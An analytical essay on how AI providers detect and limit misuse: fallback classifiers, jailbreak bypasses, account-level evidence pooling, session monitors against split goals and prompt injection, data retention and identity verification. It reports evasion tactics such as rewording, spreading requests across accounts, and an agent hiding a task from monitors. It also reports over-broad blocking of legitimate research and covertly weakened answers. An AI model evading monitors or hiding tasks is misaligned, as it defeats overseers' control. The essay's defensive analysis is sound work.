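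According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can target fewer requests, so the company could launch sooner with very few false positives. Attackers in the self-assessment test often got past visible blocks by rewording their messages, which supports the claim about probing.

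Even so, the benefits of hiding the restriction didn't justify the harm. A researcher who gets poor advice on training a model can't tell whether the idea was wrong, the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer. That doubt extends well beyond the 0.03% of traffic involved, because users can't tell whether they are affected. Honest users also can't rephrase the request, switch models or complain if they don't know the restriction exists. A provider that doesn't want to show misusers its limits can quietly log a request and act on the account later, without giving anyone deliberately bad work. This is too slow when one answer could do great harm, but AI development takes months, which leaves time to act.

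Weakening a model on purpose is also technically difficult. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in Mythos 5's reasoning, which Anthropic says it fixed before launch.

### Export controls and a stricter classifier

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

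Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor, but it also trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more.

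If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, so the new classifier prevented little direct harm and burdened honest programmers. Its main benefit was probably to help get the model back. The government's caution is easier to understand, because an outsider who sees one bypass can't easily tell what else the same technique could unlock. A wide margin makes this confusion more likely, since outsiders can report a breach whenever someone obtains something harmless that the provider chose to block.

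Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would score very low on the first criterion.

### Narrowing the biology block

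Biology took longer to fix. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. The new models were better at real laboratory problems, and Anthropic worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research. At launch, it therefore sent almost every biology query to Opus 4.8.

In testing, about 85 of every 100 biology requests that fell back under the old classifier no longer did so under the retrained classifier of 7 August. The old classifier's wide margin had therefore mostly caught requests that Anthropic came to regard as safe enough to answer. The update gave doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks, but Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

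### What the safeguards did to test scores

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much performance honest users lose because of the safeguards. The system card has scores for both on several tests, shown here as percentages.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing and extending software) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
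| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On ordinary programming, the loss was close to zero. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If those attempts had been a random selection, the score should have dropped by about 1.1 points, but it dropped by 3.7. Some of the difference may be chance. The classifiers may also have flagged the tasks on which the stronger model had the largest lead, or switching models halfway through may itself have lowered the score. The drop averages about 18 points across the attempts that fell back, or a fifth of Mythos 5's score, which happens to match the value of b assumed earlier.

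Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. People rebuild programs this way for legitimate reasons, such as replacing old software, and also to look for weaknesses.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that outside testers had more trouble. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that about 8% of its tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, and it published a blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% if every refusal counted as a failure. The safeguards must therefore have refused more than a third of the questions. Yet the same change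 in scoring barely affected the overall average, lowering the Vals index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks to another model. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A notice that a person would see in an app is easy to miss in an automated system.

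The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions. Logging usually burdens an honest user less than a refusal does, but in this case it led the foundation to forgo the service entirely.

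### The case for and against blocking widely

The main argument for Anthropic's approach is that people outside biology and drug development got the model sooner. If Anthropic had waited for the narrower biology classifier, programmers, lawyers and analysts would have got it about two months later, even though its risks lay mostly outside their work. The argument depends on the block being temporary. Biologists and drug developers were still waiting for general access in August, and with no firm end to the restriction, they gained little from the early launch.

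The possible harm also justified caution. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but it was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team. When the possible harm is that large, the calculation above supports restricting requests that are almost certainly innocent. But the block protects less against the most capable adversaries. Anthropic concedes in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

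Early red-teaming supports leaving room for minor bypasses. Before launch, participants in a public contest and other outside testers found no universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute got answers to individual attack questions within a few hours, and got through several steps of an attack after about two more days. It still could not reliably complete long attacks when the model launched. A threshold set right at the edge of dangerous help would therefore have failed almost immediately.

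However, wide blocking hinders legitimate research, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. On the hard problems of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and the weaker Opus 4.8 scored 40%, about an eighth less. That difference probably understates what researchers would lose in original work by using the weaker model. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Anthropic's response is verified access for professionals, but it planned to start its biology programme with only a small number of researchers.

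Distrust is a more general problem, and the hidden limits caused most of it. Visible fallback also annoyed people. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". But users who can see a fallback know which answers it affected and can judge the rest on their merits.

Users may also move to models with fewer safeguards. Some misusers in Anthropic's September report did, and honest users presumably do too. A misuser who settles for a weaker model gets less capable help, so the safeguard has done some good. But if an equally capable model is available with fewer restrictions, the misuser loses nothing and the first provider can no longer monitor them. Wide blocking is therefore most useful while a model is well ahead of the others, and a provider should narrow it as the others catch up. OpenAI expects powerful dual-use cybersecurity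 skills to spread rapidly. If that happens, a wide block on them would lose most of its value fairly soon.

### How OpenAI handles suspicious requests

OpenAI had used a weaker model as a fallback four months before Fable 5, but for less of its traffic. Its monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex first checked whether a conversation concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a second model reasoned about the content and classified it as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful. OpenAI then sent some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which was GPT-5.2 according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

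On a test of deliberately difficult cases, the second model caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI acknowledges that it put recall before precision and that this would sometimes block low-risk use. Rates on live traffic may be quite different, since most requests are much easier to classify.

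OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions on ambiguous requests have caused friction for people doing honest work. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted what appears to be a company statement that OpenAI planned to notify users in all versions of Codex when it rerouted their requests. If the statement is genuine, some users were at first getting a weaker model without being told. Unlike Anthropic with its AI-development limits, though, OpenAI doesn't seem to have made secrecy part of the design.

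OpenAI changed the procedure for GPT-5.6. According to its help page, Codex now holds a doubtful answer while an automated system checks it further. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without the user's knowledge. If the answer fails the check, the user gets a message that the content can't be shown, with advice to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary attack details.

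Someone with a hard problem loses less by waiting for an added check than by getting a weaker answer, and a user in a hurry can still take the weaker answer. The check is worthwhile only if it separates honest requests from harmful ones better than the original flag did, which it may not do for truly ambiguous requests.

OpenAI responds more bluntly to outside developers who connect their software to its models. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation can temporarily lose access to the models if suspicious activity exceeds a certain level. OpenAI can limit the penalty to one person if the developer labels each user's requests with a separate identifier, but without those labels, one customer's behaviour can cut off everyone else who uses the same product. In Codex, after a run of risky requests, OpenAI may apply the extra check to everything the account sends to the affected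 models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity.

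## Judging accounts and users instead of single requests

After an account sends a run of risky requests, OpenAI applies its extra check to everything the account sends, which means it is judging the account rather than the latest request. OpenAI also weighs past and repeat violations when deciding how to act against a user. A provider can go further and check who its users are before giving them full help. Account history is most useful against scattered misuse and user identity for ambiguous requests, but both are weaker evidence than they first seem.

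### Adding up weak evidence

Take some kind of request, such as a scan of a publicly reachable server, that a misuser is 1.3 times as likely to send as an honest user. One such request means almost nothing. But if the requests are independent, each of them multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.3, so

odds after n requests = prior odds × 1.3^n.

If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, the probability for a particular account grows slowly at first and then very fast:

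| Scans sent | Probability that the user is a misuser |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013% |
| 10 | 0.14% |
| 20 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 40 | 78% |
| 50 | 98% |

The table leaves out the account's other requests, which count in the user's favour. If scans make up 13% of a misuser's requests and 10% of an honest user's, each request of another kind lowers the odds of misuse by about 3%. If the provider counts every request, a typical misuser has to send about 2,000 before the odds are even, compared with about 35 scans if the provider counts only scans.

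Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out when to stop collecting evidence of this kind during the Second World War, for the inspection of military supplies. Wald's sequential test keeps a running total:

total = sum over requests of log(probability of the request from a misuser / probability of the request from an honest user).

Let α be the share of honest accounts that the provider is willing to accuse wrongly, and β the share of misusers it is willing to miss. The test then stops at one of two limits, which are approximately:

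- accuse when the total rises above log((1 − β)/α);
- clear when the total falls below log(β/(1 − α)).

No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. With α at 1 in 100,000 and β at 20%, the provider would accuse an account after 44 scans in a row, and about eight in nine accused accounts would belong to misusers. By comparison, about 1 in 126 flags from the single-request classifier in the earlier example was correct.

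Clearing accounts is riskier. With the same settings, 48 ordinary requests in a row permanently clear an account, so a patient misuser could get cleared by asking spreadsheet questions for two days. A thief could also take over an account that somebody else had used honestly for years. If the provider kept adding to the total, 500 ordinary requests would build up enough credit for the thief to send 65 scans before the total returned to zero.

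The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for factory inspection, deals with this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log-ratio for the new request).

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. An account can't build up credit through good behaviour, so the thief's first scan already counts. But no account is ever cleared, so every honest one will eventually set off a false alarm. With the limit at log(80,000), the same as Wald's upper limit above, an honest account sends at least 80,000 requests on average before that happens. That is years of use for one person, but a company whose software sends a million requests a day could set off up to about a dozen false alarms daily. Large customers therefore need a higher limit or a separate chart for each of their users.

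### When forty requests count as five

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that once we know whether a user is a misuser, one request doesn't help predict the next. The assumption fails for a tester hired to examine one network, because all 40 scans the tester runs in an afternoon belong to the same job.

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers. It gives a rough idea of the damage here:

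effective number of requests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

With a correlation of 0.2, 40 scans provide about as much evidence as 4.5 independent ones, and the probability of misuse is 0.03% instead of 78%. At that correlation, the account's scans never provide more evidence than five independent ones, no matter how many it sends.

The exact method is to judge each request given the ones before it. In the offboarding conversation, the user first asks which machines the agent is about to wipe. After that question, an administrator is about as likely as an intruder to ask for the wipe, so the second request looks alarming but adds little evidence about which one the user is.

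Some honest users behave like misusers all the time. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a professional tester, 1 in 10,000 belongs to a thief, and both send the same mixture of requests. A long history can rule out everyone else, but it can't raise the probability that the account belongs to a thief above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Pooling an account's requests works when misuse looks different from honest work over many requests. When they look the same, the provider needs other evidence, such as a contract with the network's owner.

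Misusers can also spread their requests over several accounts. Forty scans from one account give 78%, but five scans from each of eight accounts leave every account at 0.04%. The producer of false political stories mentioned earlier used 29 accounts. Providers can link accounts through shared payment cards, devices or network addresses, or through identical prompts, and add up the evidence for the whole group.

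Wrongly linking accounts does a lot of harm, though. If a provider treated everyone on a university's network as one user and counted only the scans, 50 students who each ran a single scan for a security course would look like one person who was almost certainly misusing the service. A shared payment card is better evidence than a shared network, but families and small companies share cards too. Closing every account in a linked group therefore requires much stronger evidence than investigating the group.

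### Monitors that follow a whole session

To use Wald's test, a provider has to estimate a probability for each request. Alternatively, it can have a language model read the session as it unfolds and score how suspicious it has become. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi at Oxford (2026), tested 17 such monitors on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. In some of the harmful sessions, the user split a harmful goal into requests that each looked innocent. In others, the user was honest, but the agent obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in something it read, such as an email, an attack known as prompt injection.

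The table compares four monitors, all running on Gemma 4 26B. Each figure is the share of harmful sessions that a monitor flagged when it was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Divided goals | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 82% |
| The whole session so far | The purpose of the tasks | 96% | Could not stay under 10% |
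| The whole session so far | The agent's action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotations that another model picks out | The agent's action | 93% | 99.5% |

Reading the whole session raised detection of divided goals from 78% to about 95%, which is good evidence that context helps. But a monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks did barely better than chance against injection, ranking a harmful session above a harmless one only 52% of the time. The monitors that judged what the agent did worked against both divided goals and injection.

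A 10% limit on false positives is far too loose for live traffic on its own. In the example of 10 million conversations a day, it would produce about a million false flags, or more than a thousand for each correct one. But a flag is quite strong evidence about an account, because the best monitor raises it 9.6 times as often for harmful sessions as for harmless ones. If the monitor's errors were independent, five flagged sessions in a row would raise the probability that an account is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to 89%. The errors probably aren't independent, since a user whose profession makes one harmless session look harmful will have other sessions that look harmful for the same reason.

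The monitors were much worse at finding the moment when harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. On divided goals, the best monitor's flags were well timed in only 50% of harmful sessions, and the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks reached 17%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early. They often fell on preparatory steps, and in 1 of 21 that the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened at all.

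Monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of sessions on most models even when the agent declined a harmful request at the first opportunity. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong, which is the right way to score a monitor that interrupts agents. But a provider judging the user is also interested in the harmful request itself, even if the agent refused it. An early flag is also less of a problem if it only adds to an account's total.

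Giving a monitor more text may not be enough, either. Pramod and colleagues cite a related experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several contributions to a software project. Monitors that only saw more history missed it, and only one that tracked mounting suspicion caught it. This supports using running totals like Page's.

The benchmark is artificial in ways that probably make the monitors look better than they are. A single model wrote every completion and invented the output of every tool, and language models marked where harm began in the divided tasks. When a second model repeated that marking on 40 sessions, it chose the same message in 67.5% of them. No attacker adapted to the monitors, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what the results show about deliberate evasion.

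### The conflict with zero data retention

A provider cannot compare today's request with last week's if it has deleted last week's. Anthropic accepted this limitation for most models so that it could offer zero data retention. On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched, it began requiring business customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two main reasons. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one works, and espionage or extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests.

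By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

Even the older arrangement did not delete everything. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention, and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. A cumulative-sum chart needs only the scores, so in principle a provider could pool evidence about these customers without storing their text. Without it, though, the provider could not run a better classifier over the same messages, or notice that 40 flagged requests all belonged to one job and correct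 for the correlation between them.

Many regulated companies could not accept the 30-day rule. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also limit who may read privileged legal documents or unpublished financial information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, describes a compromise that the company designed with more than 100 customers. The conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials, and any flag goes to the customer.

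The public beta opened on 23 November. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team then looks up the conversations in its own storage. After reviewing them, the team reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). On some platforms that Amazon and Google manage, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

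OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's retention rule. The two systems differ mainly in what the provider learns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer.

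| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who receives an alert | Who reads what the system flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | The customer's security team |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI |

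Letting customers review their own alerts works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an access key or if an employee is misusing an agent. It also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether it ordered a security test that week, and this is often the fact needed to settle an ambiguous case. Customer review works much less well when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. A spyware company that received an alert about its own product would report that it had found nothing wrong, and Anthropic staff cannot read the conversations to check.

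Eligibility rules reduce this risk, since the customers who helped design the system were mainly large, heavily regulated companies. OpenAI's approach leaves more power with the provider, which can act on repeated severe alerts even if the customer dismisses them all. The drawback is that OpenAI may penalise a customer over conversations its staff have never seen. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers on some models, with notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. A customer's privacy therefore depends partly on its record, which seems a sensible use of account-level evidence.

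Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its system's rolling window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this matters to anyone estimating what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. A provider could make spacing out requests less effective by keeping each account's running total, which is a single number, after the text is deleted. Anthropic's system also had a temporary weakness. Until the new safeguards were ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so for those customers it lacked the stored data it had called necessary in June.

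Help Net Security observes that the system also creates work for customers, whose security teams have another queue of alerts to staff. If most of the alerts are false, as is likely when misuse is rare, busy teams may start to dismiss them without reading them.

### OpenAI's verified access for security work

Verification tries to supply the missing fact in advance. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, users who proved their identity got fewer refusals, and security teams that needed still more permissive models could ask for an invitation. The programme now runs under the name Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI sets out which models each tier unlocks:

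| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

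Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, which is for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and testing fixes. Red covers advanced security assessments, and only businesses can apply. Trusting the wrong person does more harm when the model is stronger, so OpenAI asks for more evidence.

After an organisation is approved, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and in the Codex app the user must then switch it on for the request. Organisations may not use it in products for their own customers, resell it or test systems without the owner's permission. These controls keep the looser safeguards away from most of an organisation's traffic, which limits accidents. They do less to stop a thief who has taken over an approved user's account, because the thief can also switch Daybreak on.

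Individuals must therefore protect their accounts with a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to register one. The secret on the key must be impossible to copy, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Anyone who doesn't meet the requirement can lose approval and may have to verify their identity again. The rule blocks the most common way to steal an account, which is to trick the owner into typing a password on a fake page.

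Verification does little for software that connects through an access key, because anyone who copies the key can use it. The political hacker in Anthropic's September report relied on stolen access keys for a month. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a copied key does not work from anywhere else. Projects with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing before they can use that model. OpenAI evidently does not regard verification as a substitute for monitoring, and it is right, because an intruder inside the customer's network would pass both the key and address checks.

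### How much a verified identity is worth

Passing a check is evidence that a user is honest, and its strength depends on how much more often honest users pass than misusers do. In the earlier example of the database-wiping request, 3 in 10 senders are intruders. If half of the honest senders have verified accounts, the table shows how the chance that a verified sender is an intruder changes with the share of intruders who also get verified accounts, whether by lying, theft or purchase.

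| Intruders with verified accounts | Misuse among verified senders | Misuse among unverified senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 46% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 44% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |

With the earlier losses of 1,000 for a miss and 10 for a wrongful block, allowing a verified user's request in the top row has an expected loss of 8.5, slightly less than the 9.9 for refusing it. In the middle row, the expected loss is 79 for allowing the request and about 9 for refusing it. The programme is therefore worth having for such a request only if it keeps out about 99 in 100 intruders. That standard is demanding and becomes harder to meet over time, because a verified account is worth more to a thief or a reseller than an ordinary one.

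The last column shows that the programme leaves honest users who never apply worse off. Before the programme, 30% of the senders were intruders. Afterwards, intruders make up 46% of the unverified senders, so a provider has more reason to refuse the honest users in that group, although those users have done nothing differently.

Verification also gives misusers who pass it more time before they look suspicious. In the top row, it divides the odds of misuse by 50, so an account that passed would have to send 15 more scans of the kind described above to look as suspicious as it would have without the check. Misusers who pass have far more time if the provider stops watching verified users.

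### Verifying biologists

When Anthropic added classifiers against biological weapons in 2025, it exempted some users from them. Its Life Sciences Verification Program is intended to grant such exemptions to biologists more systematically. The program matters most for virology, toxicology and molecular design, where Fable 5 still diverts requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's plan to start with only a few researchers is defensible because providers must rely more on verification in biology than in cybersecurity. Biology has no equivalent of a system owner who can authorize the work, so a virologist can show only an employer, a laboratory and perhaps a safety committee's approval. These establish competence but not what the work is for, and competence makes a malicious user more dangerous. Identity checks are best at keeping out amateurs without credentials, but Anthropic's recent worry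 has been about well-resourced groups that have plenty of credentials.

The programme could still resolve a large share of honest requests. If nearly everyone who asks about growing a particular virus works in a known laboratory, the provider can serve most of them and examine the rest closely. Approval for one project would be safer than approval for all of biology. A vaccine group approved for work on measles would have no obvious reason to ask about bird flu, so the provider would learn more from such a request than from the same request by an unknown user.

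### What happened when banks checked their customers

Banks have done such checks for longer. A bank must establish who a customer is, who really owns a company that opens an account, and what the account is for. It then watches whether the transactions fit the stated purpose. Cash deposits every evening are normal for a bakery but should attract attention if they come from a consultancy. OpenAI similarly asks Daybreak applicants which kinds of security work they plan to do, which would let it compare what they do with what they said.

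The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tells banks to match the depth of these checks to the risk. A foreign official with a network of companies needs far more scrutiny than a pensioner with a savings account, who needs little. The equivalent for an AI provider is to let most people use most capabilities without proving anything and to reserve checks for the few capabilities that could do grave harm. Daybreak's tiers come fairly close to this.

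Many banks responded to the expense by dropping whole groups of customers, a practice called de-risking. If a thorough check costs 500 a year and a small money-transfer business brings in 100, the bank loses money on that customer even if the business is honest. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Some of those closures were surely justified. A similar share of banks had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attracted heavier regulatory oversight, which is better evidence of de-risking.

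In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profits, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad also reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. The Financial Action Task Force had warned in 2014 that cutting off entire classes of customer was not a risk-based approach and could push payments into poorly monitored channels.

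The comparison has limits. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for one bad customer, so banks have a strong reason to avoid doubtful ones. AI providers don't yet face penalties on that scale. A person without a bank account also loses far more than a programmer who gets standard safeguards or a weaker model. But the economics are similar, because reviewing one application from a company with 500 security staff helps 500 people, while reviewing an independent researcher's application takes nearly as much work and helps one.

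### Who gets left out, and who gets in

Independent researchers find many software flaws, often without an employer or a client to vouch for them. Daybreak admits them to Blue but, with a few exceptions, not to Red, so most cannot get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security ecosystem. That may be a reasonable way to ration a scarce service, but it is unrelated to whether the applicant is dangerous, and it favours large organisations. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so honest security researchers there have no way to prove their honesty.

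The checks can fail. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It asked them to apply again but did not guarantee that they would get it back. An organisation can plan around such an interruption more easily than someone who works alone.

Verification also ends anonymity. A researcher who studies a government's spyware may have good reasons not to give an American company both their passport and their questions about that spyware, since hackers could steal the records or a court could demand them. A trusted third party could reduce this risk by confirming that a user is a known professional without telling the provider which one. The third party would still have to be able to connect the user to an account after serious misuse, so this protects users from snooping and most leaks but not from a court order. The provider would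 also find it harder to tell when two accounts belong to the same person, unless the third party gave each person the same pseudonym every time.

The strongest reply to concerns about these losses is that most people can decline to take part. That holds only while the unverified service remains good. If providers restrict ordinary users further each time they expand verified access, identity checks will become compulsory in practice for security researchers and biologists. A provider should therefore judge a programme partly by what happens to the people outside it, for example whether more of their requests are refused after it opens.

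Insiders can pass verification checks because what they say about themselves is true. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The scientist died before trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the culprit had the credentials, employer and authorised access to pathogens that a verification programme would look for.

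Pooling evidence doesn't help much here either, because an insider's harmful requests may closely resemble their legitimate work. Colleagues are better placed to notice, because they know what the person is supposed to be working on. This is an advantage of sending alerts to the customer, as long as the insider isn't the one who reads them. For the few most dangerous tasks, a provider could also require a second person at the same institution to approve the work, as banks do for large transfers. A lone insider would then have to recruit or deceive that person. The rule would not stop a state weapons programme, because the second person would approve the work.

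## Human review and random audits

An insider whose harmful requests look like ordinary work may never trigger an alert, so a provider will catch such a person only if someone also reads conversations that triggered no alert. People can read very few of these. In the earlier example, about 2,200 of the 2 million unclassified conversations are misuse. If reviewers have time for 1,000 conversations, they will read one in 2,000, so it matters a great deal how the provider selects them.

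### Four ways to choose cases

Suppose that the 2 million include these four conversations, with p as the classifier's estimate that each is misuse:

| Conversation | p | Harm if it is misuse | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bulk order of product reviews | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| A scan of a company's network | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| A question about growing a virus | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| A polite email to a pensioner | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

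A provider that reads the most suspicious cases first will start with the product reviews. One that reads the most uncertain cases first will start with the scan, and one that ranks by expected harm will start with the virus. None of these rankings will get a reviewer to the email, even if it is part of a fraud. Only a random draw could select it, with a chance of 1 in 2,000.

Reviewers catch the most misuse per hour by reading the most suspicious cases, which is why fraud investigators work that way. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that gives investigators 100 alerts a day from a stream in which about 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent. If those 100 transactions were drawn at random, they would include one fraud every five days on average, and Carcillo and colleagues conclude that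 this would be unworkable in any real system.

But it also brings back the selective labels problem, since nobody checks the cases the model doesn't suspect. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Their results suggest that the insurer's model may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigates. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, appeared to fix this. In the example, that rule would send about 910 of the 1,000 reviews to the 40,000 high-scoring conversations and 90 to the other 1.96 million.

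Reviewing and labeling the cases a classifier is least sure about is a common way to improve it, since those labels should improve it most. This works badly for ambiguous usage, because more labels cannot resolve the ambiguity. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) warns that methods that don't separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge keep selecting such cases and waste investigators' time. New kinds of fraud are more likely to appear where the model lacks knowledge, so a provider that wants useful labels should look for unfamiliar conversations. Neither approach finds misuse that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence.

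Ranking by expected harm prevents the most damage if the estimates are right. Meta ranks its review queues in roughly this way, using predicted views, predicted severity and review time, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*. Including review time can greatly narrow the gap between cases. If a biologist needs an hour for the virus question and a reviewer needs five minutes for the scan, their expected harms of 1,000 and 50 become about 17 and 10 per minute of review.

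Delayed review also causes harm differently for AI providers than for social media platforms. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from a post in the queue as proportional to the views it collects before anyone reviews it. An AI conversation collects no views, so the harm from waiting depends on whether the user is still active. A provider should review a suspicious session that is still running before one that ended last week. However, reviewers who follow this ranking never reach harms whose severity nobody has estimated, or petty misuse that adds up over thousands of accounts.

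A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one case of misuse. That is by far the lowest yield of the options, but a random sample can include any kind of misuse. It also lets the provider estimate the total amount of misuse, and it can deter people whom no classifier would flag.

### The audit rate that deters

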